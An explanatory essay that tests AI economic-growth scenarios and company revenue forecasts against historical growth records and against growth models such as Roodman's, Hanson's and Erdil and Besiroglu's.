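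Pritchett and Summers show that extrapolating from Denmark's income per person in 1910, at its growth rate around that time of 1.9% a year, would have predicted its 2010 income with an error of about 1%. That century included two world wars, electrification and the arrival of the computer. They caution that the forecast works because Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean produce the same forecast.

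Even constant percentage growth may be too optimistic a description of the frontier. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once the level reaches 200. If so, returning to faster percentage growth would require a larger break with the past than the usual models suggest.

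The world economy's fastest years since 1960 were 1964 and 1973, when output grew about 6.5%. It grew a little over 6% in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. The fastest decade was the 1960s, when growth averaged slightly more than 5% a year while Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States.

World growth has since been slower. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow 3.3% that year and the US economy 2.4%. The US economy grew 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Its fastest growth in any year since 1960 was about 7%, in 1984.

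### The very long record

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods, or modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate. The yearly percentages below are converted from his doubling times.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
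| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

In each mode, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, the economy would double in one to three weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson expected a doubling time measured in days.

The dates and rates for industry look odd because the model treats industrialisation as a long, gradual transition that was still going on when Hanson wrote. His formula makes world growth a weighted average of the growth rates of the old and new modes. The weights are equal in 2020, so the model implies world growth of almost 6% a year by then, rising towards 11.6%.

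Actual growth has fallen well short of that. Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. In Hanson's alternative model, a simple sum of four exponential curves, industrial-era output doubles every 15 years. That is growth of 4.7% a year, which is closer to the recent average but still above it.

Roodman's own model has no separate modes. In it, growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger, apart from random shocks:

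growth rate ≈ s × (world output)^B

Here s is a constant. From data going back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. This is because a bigger world has more people to make discoveries, which everyone can then use. Projected forward, the formula sends output to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman, who doesn't believe in infinite output, reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse.

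In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an earlier formula of this type to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As that date approached, the population was a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. Roodman's formula has also been wrong so far. According to the formula, the doubling of world output since 2000 should have raised the growth rate by almost half, but it did not.

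The early data are weak. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, so the economist Brad De Long estimated it from population by assuming a relationship between population growth and income per person. The population figures are also rough. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six datasets it considers "educated guess-work". For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on speculation from 1960. Hanson replaced this with genetic estimates, which put the population at about ten thousand people two million years ago. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes Hanson's complaints about the older figures but finds that its overall conclusions don't seem sensitive to those figures.

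Growth rates have risen enormously at least once, which is clear even though the historical data are very bad. An economy growing 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years, so farming societies must have grown far more slowly than 1% a year for most of their history.

It is much harder to tell whether the rise was smooth or came in steps. In a discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high, which is consistent with the Industrial Revolution being a distinct break. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past. Hanson's forecast of another episode extrapolates from only two or three earlier transitions. His growth rate for the period before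 the oldest transition is based on the size of animal brains rather than an estimate of output.

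## Comparing the stories with the record

A growth rate can look ordinary or absurd depending on which past case it is compared with. Five rules for matching cases keep the comparison fair, and breaking any one of them can reverse the result.

Growth in a scenario should be compared with a past case of the same kind, so an industry should be compared with an industry. In AI 2027, the robot zones double their output every year. The zones are an industry inside an economy, so American munitions output, which nearly tripled every year from 1940 to 1943, is a better comparison than China's whole economy, which grew 15% in its best year.

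A fair comparison also needs companies of similar starting size. Moderna multiplied its revenue by 23 in a single year, but it started from $0.8 billion, while OpenBrain's fourfold rise starts from $35 billion. Before the AI developers, no company in Epoch AI's search had much more than doubled its revenue from anywhere near that level.

The past growth used for comparison should also have lasted as long as the growth in the story. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, its best year, which is more than twice Aschenbrenner's 30% a year. But if he meant 30% a year for a whole decade, the right comparison is Guyana's average from 2015 to 2024, which was about 20% a year even with the oil boom in the second half.

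Comparisons of output growth should use inflation-adjusted figures for both the scenario and the historical record. China's real GDP grew 13% in 1994, but its GDP at current prices grew 36%, mostly because of inflation. Using the 36% figure would put 30% growth within the record of a very large country.

Company growth rates are comparable only if the start and end figures are both run rates or both annual revenue. If Altman's $100 billion by 2027 was a run rate, it requires growth of 2.2 times a year, the same as Nvidia averaged in its best two years. Measuring growth from OpenAI's 2025 annual revenue instead would give 2.8 times a year, which would wrongly appear to be a new record.

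### The table

Comparing the two rates also requires a common scale. In percentages, quadrupling in a year is three times as fast as doubling, but in multiples it is only twice as fast. Logarithms settle the matter, because they count doublings:

ratio = ln(story's yearly multiple) / ln(historical yearly multiple)

Quadrupling is two doublings and doubling is one, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 2 means the quantity in the story doubles in half the time, whether it is a company's revenue or a country's GDP.

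The table uses three verdicts:

- **Within the record:** a unit of the same kind and roughly similar size has grown at least this fast for at least this long.
- **Beyond it for that size or duration:** some unit of the same kind has grown this fast, but it was much smaller or kept going for less time.
- **Beyond it outright:** no unit of the same kind has ever grown this fast.

Several rows in the table rest on assumptions. Amodei and Aschenbrenner don't say how long the growth would last, so the table assumes a decade for both, which is the more demanding reading. For RAND's Agent World, the table adds its 3.8-percentage-point advantage over Tool World to an assumed 2% growth in Tool World. The historical maxima for countries come from the United States and China, the two largest economies. The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues keep their original names.

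| Story and quantity | Starting size | Implied yearly growth | Duration | Nearest historical maximum | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 plan, revenue | $13 billion | 1.95× | 3 years | 2.0× (Nvidia, from $27 billion) | 1.0 | Within |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2030, revenue | $13 billion | 1.85× | 5 years | 1.7× (Nvidia, from $17 billion) | 1.2 | Beyond for that size |
| AI 2027, run rate during 2026 | $18 billion | 3.1× | 1 year | 4.5× (Anthropic, 2026) | 0.7 | Within |
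| AI 2027, revenue in 2027, judged in April 2025 | $35 billion | 4× | 1 year | 2.3× (Nvidia, from $27 billion) | 1.7 | Beyond for that size |
| The same, judged in late 2026 | $35 billion | 4× | 1 year | About 3× (Anthropic, in seven months) | 1.3 | Beyond for that size |
| Modest scenario, GDP | US economy | 2.4% | 1 year | 7% (fastest US year since 1953) | 0.4 | Within |
| Substantial scenario, GDP | US economy | 5.5% | 1 year | 7% (fastest US year since 1953) | 0.8 | Within |
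| Agent World, GDP | US economy | 5.8% | 20 years | 10% (China, 1982–2011) | 0.6 | Within |
| AI 2027, GDP in 2027 (rough estimate) | US economy | 7–14% | 1 year | 19% (US, 1942) | 0.4–0.8 | Within |
| Extreme scenario, GDP from mid-2026 | US economy | 10% | 3.5 years | 14% (US, 1940–44) | 0.7 | Within |
| Extreme scenario, final year | US economy | 16.6% | 1 year | 19% (US, 1942) | 0.9 | Within |
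| Amodei, GDP | Not stated | 10–15% | 10 years | 11% (China, 2002–11) | 0.9–1.3 | Within at 10%, beyond for that size at 15% |
| Situational Awareness, GDP | Not stated | 30% | 10 years | 11% (China, 2002–11) | 2.5 | Beyond for that size |
| AI 2027, robot zones | About 1% of US GDP | 100% | 2 years | 190% (US munitions, 1940–43) | 0.7 | Within |
| Plan A, world GDP | World economy | 70% | 10 years | 5% (1960s) | About 10 | Beyond outright |

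In October 2025, Epoch AI could find no company that had grown as fast as OpenAI planned to (first row) from such a high level. Three months later, Nvidia closed a fiscal year with revenue of about $216 billion. Its revenue had grown by factors of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.7 in three successive years, slightly faster than OpenAI's planned 2.3, 2 and 1.6, and from a base twice as large. OpenAI could therefore meet its plan without setting a record, but it would have to roughly match the best three years any company of that size had achieved before the AI developers.

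### AI 2027's fourfold rise

The fourfold rise in revenue runs from $35 billion for 2026, on AI Futures Project's side panel, to Dean's figure of $140 billion for 2027. When the story appeared in April 2025, the nearest case was Nvidia, whose revenue had grown from $27 billion to $61 billion in one fiscal year, a multiple of 2.26. The ratio of the two rises, measured in logarithms, is 1.7 (ln 4 / ln 2.26 = 1.386 / 0.815). Moderna and others had grown faster, but from much lower revenue, so the verdict is "beyond it for that size".

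If revenue starts from Dean's own 2026 figure of $45 billion, it has to grow only 3.1-fold, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. That growth would still have broken the corporate record as it stood when the story was published.

In late 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue was on course to multiply by about 11 that year, but it started from $4.6 billion, so the comparison breaks the rule about size. Its run rate is a better match. You and Bye report that it more than tripled from $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so by the end of March it was above $27 billion, about Nvidia's starting size. By the end of October it had nearly tripled again, to $81 billion. That seven-month rise was already larger than Nvidia's in its best full year.

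To quadruple its run rate within twelve months, Anthropic would need to reach roughly $110 billion to $120 billion by the end of March 2027. That requires growth of 6–8% a month from November. The company grew 14% in October but only about 4.5% a month in August and September, so it may or may not reach that level. Until then the conclusion holds, though the ratio has fallen from 1.7 to about 1.3.

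The two leading companies together have already grown this fast. Their combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $131 billion at the end of October, a 4.4-fold increase in ten months. OpenBrain is a single company and would have to win nearly all of that growth itself. Still, the combined figure shows that customers can increase their spending on AI this fast from a base of $30 billion.

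Actual revenue is also ahead of the story. AI Futures Project had predicted a run rate of $18 billion for the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. The project says respondents to a separate forecasting survey underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 by about half. In 2026 the leader is Anthropic, with annual revenue likely to be around $50 billion instead of the panel's $35 billion. Reaching $140 billion in 2027 would then take a multiple of 2.8 instead of 4, but from a larger base. The nearest case is now Nvidia's second year of rapid growth, when revenue multiplied by 2.1 from $61 billion, and the ratio is still about 1.4.

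### The Anthropic Institute's 15%

Korinek and colleagues call the 15.4% growth in their extreme scenario unprecedented. By the ordinary definition of growth, the figure is 16.6%. The table below compares the scenario with the fastest growth on record over three lengths of time. The peacetime column covers the five East Asian economies, and the last column comes from the US national accounts.

| Duration | Extreme scenario | Peacetime maximum | US maximum, including war |
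|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16.6% | 15% (China, 1984) | 19% (1942) |
| Five years | 8% | 13% (Singapore, 1968–72) | 14% (1940–44) |
| Ten years | 16.6%, if it continued | 11% (Taiwan, 1964–73; China, 2002–11) | 10% (1934–43) |

The scenario's one-year growth is slightly higher than in China's best year and slightly lower than in America's. It is therefore "unprecedented" for a large economy in peacetime, but the United States grew faster in each year from 1941 to 1943.

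Averaged over the five years to the start of 2030, GDP in the scenario grows by about 8% a year, a rate that several East Asian economies have exceeded for longer. The average is no higher because the fastest growth comes only at the end. GDP grows by about 7.6% a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2029, and then by 16.6% in the last twelve months.

The ten-year row extends the scenario past the point where its model stops. Korinek and colleagues mention that incomes would double every five years if the final rate were sustained, but they do not predict that it will be. "15% a year through the 2030s" is a much stronger claim than "15% a year by 2030". Its ratio is 1.5, and the verdict changes to "beyond it for that size".

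Many of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were also worried about whether rapid growth could last a decade. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had. The United States came close to being an exception when its output rose by about 10% a year from 1933 to 1943, but that decade began at the bottom of the Depression and ended at the height of wartime mobilisation. The economists are right about growth beyond a previous peak. From its 1929 peak to 1943, US output grew by an average of only 5% a year.

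### How far the verdicts depend on war and catch-up growth

Leaving out the war years changes two verdicts in the main table to "beyond it for that size or duration". The ratio for the extreme scenario's final year rises from 0.9 to 1.1, because China's 15% becomes the maximum. The ratio for the robot zones rises from 0.7 to 1.8, because the next-fastest industry is American car making, which grew by nearly 50% a year from 1900 to 1910.

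Like the robot zones in their early stage, the wartime munitions industry drew on the existing economy. It took over car plants, and AI Futures Project expects the young robot economy to depend on shipments from the human economy and to cannibalise its equipment. The project writes that the robots' needs eventually exceed what the human economy can supply, and the wartime record is no guide to growth after that. Munitions rose from about 1.5% of American output in 1940 to nearly a fifth in 1943, and munitions output then levelled off. There is no precedent for an industry that keeps doubling after reaching a fifth of the economy.

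Excluding catch-up growth as well has a larger effect. The fastest peacetime growth in a leading economy was about 13%, in the United States in 1936, but that was recovery from the Depression. Since the Korean War ended in 1953, the highest rate for one year is 7%, in the United States in 1984, and even that was partly a rebound from recession. Growth in the extreme scenario's final year is 2.3 times that rate. Agent World, which looked undemanding compared with China's record, would need growth of 5.8% a year for twenty years. The highest US average over twenty years since the Second World War is a little over 4%, from 1950 to 1969. Of the GDP stories in the table, only the modest and substantial scenarios stay clearly within this narrower record, though the substantial scenario's 5.5% would still beat the best year of the dot-com boom, which was 4.7% in 1999.

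Aschenbrenner's 30% growth fails every version of the test for a large economy. Its only precedent is Equatorial Guinea, which averaged more than 30% a year between 1995 and 2004, during its oil boom, according to World Bank figures that have been much revised. Plan A describes growth in the whole world, which has no such precedent. World output has not grown by more than about 6.5% in any year since 1960, or faster than that over any earlier period that economists have estimated.

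The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for British policymakers but gives their growth only in words, so they cannot go in the table. In "Slow Burn", AI brings "minimal economic uplift", and a market correction in 2028 slows British growth without causing a recession. If adoption stays difficult, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. Rich countries have already grown that fast, so the verdict is "within". "Open Frontier", with a "modest" uplift, is probably within the record too. In "Take-Off", decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive in a few years and growth is "substantial", which could mean 4% or 40% and is too vague to compare with the record.

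### Revenue as a share of GDP

The rule about starting size is harder to apply across long periods. Correcting for inflation isn't enough, because the economy has also grown in real terms and a bigger economy has room for bigger companies. The next table therefore gives revenue as a share of GDP, as Epoch AI suggests. Its last column shows the revenue that would equal the same share of US GDP in 2026.

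| Company and year | Revenue | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1912 | $42 million | 0.11% | $36 billion |
| General Motors, 1955 | $12.4 billion | 2.9% | $920 billion |
| Walmart, 1996 | $105 billion | 1.3% | $410 billion |
| Google, 2005 | $6.1 billion | 0.05% | $15 billion |
| Nvidia, 2022 | $27 billion | 0.10% | $33 billion |
| OpenBrain, 2026 | $35 billion | 0.11% | $35 billion |
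| OpenBrain, 2027 | $140 billion | 0.43% | $136 billion |

A search for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue would miss the Ford of 1912, even after correcting for inflation. But as a share of the economy, Ford was as large that year as OpenBrain is in 2026. Its sales rose 2.1-fold the next year, to $89 million. Nvidia, a century later, also slightly more than doubled from the same relative size, and neither company came near a fourfold rise.

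Relative to the American economy, General Motors' revenue in 1955 was almost seven times as large as OpenBrain's would be in 2027. Other companies have been far larger by this measure, so the unusual part of the story is how fast OpenBrain grows. The comparison slightly overstates OpenBrain's size, because an AI company sells worldwide and General Motors sold mostly to Americans. OpenBrain's $140 billion would be only about 0.1% of world output.

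Measuring a company's revenue as a share of GDP hardly changes its growth over a single year. If revenue quadruples while nominal GDP rises 5%, the company's share rises by a factor of 3.8. The difference is larger over a decade or more. Walmart's revenue grew about ninefold between 1986 and 1996, but US nominal GDP grew by about three-quarters, so Walmart's share rose only about fivefold.

The same correction explains part of an apparent trend. FutureSearch calculates that the record time for a company to go from nothing to a $100 billion run rate is falling by 40% a decade. Between 2016 and 2026, $100 billion also shrank by 40% as a share of US GDP at current prices. The two percentages match by coincidence, because lowering a revenue target by 40% does not cut the time needed to reach it by 40%. A company growing by a third each year reaches $60 billion less than two years before it reaches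 $100 billion. Google took almost two decades from its founding to reach $100 billion, so a 40% cut would save nearly eight years. Most of the speed-up, if it continues, must therefore come from companies growing faster.

### A ceiling on revenue growth

Besides comparing a growth rate with historical maxima, one can calculate how long it could continue before revenue outgrew the economy that pays for it. The six-year figure from You and Bye starts from frontier AI revenue of around one-thousandth of the world economy. Revenue that triples each year grows roughly tenfold every two years, so it would take about six years to grow a thousandfold.

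A more exact version lets the world economy grow too. If W is world output, R is revenue, and m and w are their yearly multiples, then:

years until revenue equals world output = ln(W/R) / (ln m − ln w)

With W at about $120 trillion, R at the two companies' combined $105 billion, m at 3 and w at 1.05, the companies' revenue would equal world GDP after 7.04 / 1.05, or 6.7 years. Total sales can exceed GDP because companies' sales include inputs bought from one another, but doubling the ceiling to allow for this adds only about eight months. If the world economy grew by 30% a year from the start, the companies' revenue would still reach world GDP within eight and a half years.

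You and Bye do not consider this a reasonable forecast, because they expect the developers to run out of easy technical gains as their products mature and most potential customers adopt them. Growth at other technology companies has slowed in steps, and You and Bye sketch a path from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% growth and eventually to 20–30%. If the combined run rate tripled, then doubled, then grew by half, it would be $945 billion in August 2029, or about 0.7% of world output. Tripling in all three years would give $2.8 trillion. You and Bye use the six-year figure to argue that either AI revenue growth slows within that time or AI transforms the whole economy.

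The table applies the formula to several revenue paths. The last column gives the latest date by which each path must have slowed. Well before then, the companies would need an implausible share of all spending, so the table also shows when their revenue would reach 10% of world output. For comparison, all manufacturing makes up only about 16% of world output.

| Revenue path | Starting point | Yearly multiple | 10% of world output | All world output |
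|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its earlier pace | $81 billion, October 2026 | 10 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Both companies, pace of early 2026 | $105 billion, August 2026 | 7.5 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Both companies, tripling | $105 billion, August 2026 | 3 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Both companies, pace of August–October 2026 | $131 billion, October 2026 | 2.4 | 2032 | 2035 |
| AI 2027, Dean's figures extended | $140 billion, 2027 | 3.1 | 2031 | 2033 |
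| OpenAI's forecast extended | $280 billion, 2030 | 1.85 | 2037 | 2041 |

None of the stories reaches the ceiling within the years it covers. AI 2027's revenue figures stop in 2027, and OpenAI's forecast stops in 2030, when the company's revenue would be about 0.2% of world output. The ceiling only limits how far a reader can extrapolate beyond those years. The limit is tightest for Anthropic, whose tenfold growth cannot last beyond the end of the decade, however strong demand is.

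If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would be rising by more each year than world output normally does some years before it reached the ceiling. World output normally rises by about $4 trillion a year in real terms. The companies' revenue would pass $2 trillion in the spring of 2029 and rise by more than $4 trillion over the following year. From then on, customers could pay for the increase only if they cut other spending or if the world economy grew faster than usual.

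## Whether AI could make an economy grow faster than any has before

Past growth rates are a good guide to the future only if whatever limited them still applies. Economists who take explosive growth seriously argue that the main limit was the number of people, and that AI could remove it. The standard equation for an economy's output shows why:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is productivity. If α is 0.3, a 10% rise in capital alone raises output by about 3%.

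Investment can increase capital (K) but not labor (L). Suppose an economy produces 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, roughly the American ratio. It invests 25% of its output, which adds 10% to the capital stock each year, while 5% of the stock wears out, so capital grows 5%. Because the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the last. By the time capital has doubled, output has risen only 23%, and capital is growing just over 1% a year. Growth stops once output is 35% above its starting level. Investing half of output would raise that limit to 81%.

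Further growth needs more people or better ideas, and until now ideas have also come from people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review this theory and note that it implies a highest sustained growth rate close to the highest rate of population growth, about 3% a year. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if an economy could build AI workers the way it builds machines.

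### If machines did all the work

If machines do all the labour, every input is a form of capital and the equation becomes:

Y = A × K

Here A is simply the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. If s is the share of output invested and δ the share of capital that wears out, the economy grows at a rate of:

growth = s × A − δ

With the same figures as before, that is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5% a year. Growth no longer fades, because new machines come with machine workers to run them. But 5% is only half of China's growth rate over thirty years, so full automation doesn't produce explosive growth by itself. Capital also has to become much more productive, as the table shows for a depreciation rate of 5%.

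| Output per dollar of capital | Growth if 25% of output is invested | Growth if 40% is invested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 5% | 11% |
| $0.80 | 15% | 27% |
| $1.40 | 30% | 51% |

Capital would become more productive if an AI worker cost much less than the capital that a human worker's output would justify. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost from the computing power of the human brain, for which their best guess is 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 computing prices, that comes to about $15,000 for each AI worker. In their model, the economy then grows 30% a year if it invests a fifth of its output, which implies that a dollar of capital produces $1.50 of output a year. They ignore depreciation. If capital lost 30% of its value each year, as fast-ageing chips might, the economy would have to invest two-fifths of its output to grow as fast.

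The result is sensitive to the assumed cost of $15,000 per AI worker. Growth in the model is proportional to that cost raised to the power −0.7, so a tenfold higher cost cuts growth from 30% to 6%. A tenfold error is quite possible, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by at least that much. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%.

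Falling prices have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of computing costs every 2.5 years, which would make the same AI worker sixteen times cheaper after a decade. But their estimate leaves out how a rush to buy chips would affect prices. They also calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the American labour force. The chip industry would have to expand enormously before AI labour became plentiful.

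### When growth itself speeds up

So far A has stayed constant. If AI also does research, A rises, and growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β and use a common equation for research:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

I is the amount of research and c is a constant. Dividing by A^φ makes each improvement harder than the last. In the long run, 1% more research raises productivity by λ/φ percent, while 1% more capital raises output by β percent. When reinvested output pays for both, growth accelerates if:

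λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. If machines do all the work and β is 1, λ/φ + β is 1.32. Doubling every input then multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, so there is more to reinvest and the next doubling comes sooner. In today's economy, investment can expand capital but not labour, so β is only about 0.3. The sum is then about 0.62, so growth from reinvestment fades.

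Growth can accelerate and still take a long time to become explosive. If productivity responds at once to the amount of research, output in the automated economy above, with 40 cents of output per dollar of capital, grows by about 7.5% in the first year, and growth passes 30% a year after roughly two decades. The wait would be shorter if companies suddenly had millions of AI researchers, as in AI 2027, and longer if productivity responded to research with a delay. The theory therefore supports explosive growth at some point this century much more strongly than explosive growth within two years of a breakthrough.

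### Three estimates and their assumptions

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy applies this reasoning to a range of growth models. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gives a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. His case depends on the assumption that capital can effectively replace labour, which would restore the feedback loop that broke around 1900.

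Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of AI causing explosive growth at about even. Their estimate covers both widespread automation and the explosive growth that follows, so the chance they give to explosive growth once such AI exists must be higher than 50%. They don't count rebounds from a disaster as explosive growth, and they warn against high confidence because they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

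Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer simulation in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital. More computing power trains AI systems that can do more tasks and runs more copies of them, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much automating the others raises output. As AI takes over all labour, the simulated economy approaches the Y = A × K case.

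Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports that GATE's default settings produce growth of 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's creators, said he did not expect US growth to average 30% over the following ten years. Cunningham also quotes growth above 20% once AI does 30% of tasks, while the simulation mentioned at the start had 12% growth at 40% of tasks. The two figures must come from different settings, so the results depend heavily on the settings chosen.

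The planner is the least realistic part of the model. It knows in advance how much computing power each task will require, and it counts every benefit of research to society, whereas a company counts only its own profit. According to Cunningham, the planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is about 56 times the $448 billion or so that the five largest American technology investors spent that year on capital projects of all kinds, according to an Epoch AI estimate that the Forecasting Research Institute cites. Wachter and Wachter's figure for the same companies is lower still. Users can make the planner uncertain or short-sighted, and both changes reduce investment. Other assumptions lower the model's projected growth. GATE assumes that productivity doesn't grow outside AI and that AI doesn't speed up research in other fields, so it leaves out the acceleration described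 above.

### Tasks that resist automation

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day. As other work gets cheaper, such services take a growing share of spending and hold back economic growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a model of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in some versions, growth stays limited even with nearly complete automation. Economists also call the tasks that hold back growth "weak links".

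For example, if a project has ten stages that each last a month, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months and the firm finishes projects 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes the nine stages instantaneous, the project still takes a month, so the gain cannot exceed a factor of ten. The limit rises only if the people who worked on the other nine stages can help with the tenth. With ten times the staff, the last stage might take three days, and the total gain would be a factor of 100.

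The same arithmetic applies to an economy in which σ, the ease of substituting one task for another, is 0.5. If people must still do a fraction f of tasks and machine work on the rest is unlimited, output rises by a factor of:

- f^(−1/(1−σ)) if workers can move to the remaining tasks
- f^(−σ/(1−σ)) if they cannot

| Tasks only people can do | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers can't move | σ = 0.33, workers move | σ = 0.33, workers can't move |
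|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The hundredfold rise for 10% of tasks comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who use it to argue that explosive growth could happen even without full automation, since output that rises a hundredfold in less than about 18 years grows by more than 30% a year on average. But the example assumes that workers can change occupations, for instance from accountant to nurse or electrician. If they can't, output rises only tenfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if that rise takes less than nine years.

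The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those measure substitution between capital and labour, which may differ from substitution between tasks. They concede that explosive growth could well be impossible if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and σ were about a third, as might happen if AI remained too unreliable to work unsupervised. Output would then rise eightfold at most.

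Their main reply is that removing a bottleneck is valuable. Suppose AI takes over 1% of all tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and workers can move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by less than 3% a year for the first fifty years, about 8% a year for the next forty, and 67% a year for the nine after that, because automating each of the last tasks removes a limit on everything else. Slow growth early in automation is therefore weak evidence about growth later on. The reply fails if some tasks can never be automated, and an economy could grow slowly for decades before anyone found out.

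### Harder ideas, scarce inputs and regulation

New ideas have become harder to find, with each improvement in productivity taking more researchers than the last. The acceleration condition already includes this through φ, and with Bloom's estimate, growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. But that estimate is based on human researchers in one country, and returns could fall further. If productivity rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, as Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found, λ/φ would shrink as the economy advanced. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that the difficulty of finding ideas would alone prevent explosive growth, because a cheap enough AI workforce could expand output quickly even without new ideas.

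Land and energy are harder to multiply. If machines do all the work but fixed resources account for part of production, β falls below 1. A β of 0.68 would mean these resources account for about a third of production, but their share today is probably much smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how much room is left for growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy that people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. In principle, output could grow about 67-fold before land ran out, even if each unit of output used as much land as it does now.

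These physical limits say little about a story set in the next few years, in which the shortage would be of power stations and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China expanded its economy by 15% in its best year, and that 30% is only twice as fast. But building faster also costs more. GATE includes this cost in an equation:

cost of investment = I + a × I² / (2K)

I is the new capital, K is the existing stock, and a is roughly the number of years in which the stock can double without serious strain. Suppose a is 5 and 5% of the capital wears out each year. If the stock grows 5% a year, the economy pays a quarter more than the basic price of its new capital. At 30% growth, it pays almost 90% more. Even if a dollar of capital yielded $1.50 of output a year, growing at 30% would then require investing 44% of output, compared with 23% at the basic price.

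Governments could also restrict AI, for example by limiting large training runs or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because any country that relaxed them would gain so much. They compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s.

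That example supports a forecast about this century better than one about 2028, because the English bans lasted for decades before Parliament lifted them. A five-year delay would barely change Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, but it would make the economic forecast in AI 2027 wrong.

### Slow adoption and the demand for human work

New technologies usually take a long time to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise their work around them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a slow enough transition would prevent explosive growth. In their example, output rises 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, which is growth of 12% a year. That is below the 30% that counts as explosive, but faster than any large economy has sustained for more than a few years. They think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation.

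Some economists expect far less because they think AI will do only a small part of all work. Cunningham's survey of forecasts includes Daron Acemoglu's well-known 2024 calculation. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of American tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%, total productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

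Faster adoption would not change that result much. If firms automated all of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the same calculation would give about 0.3 points a year. The figure is low mainly because of the modest savings and the 20% estimate of exposed tasks, which is based on a 2023 assessment of language models. Cunningham also lists a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI learns to do every task within twenty years, growth reaches 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. Acemoglu and Korinek could agree on the economics and still get such different results, because Acemoglu fixes the list of tasks that AI can do, while Korinek and Suh let it grow to include every task.

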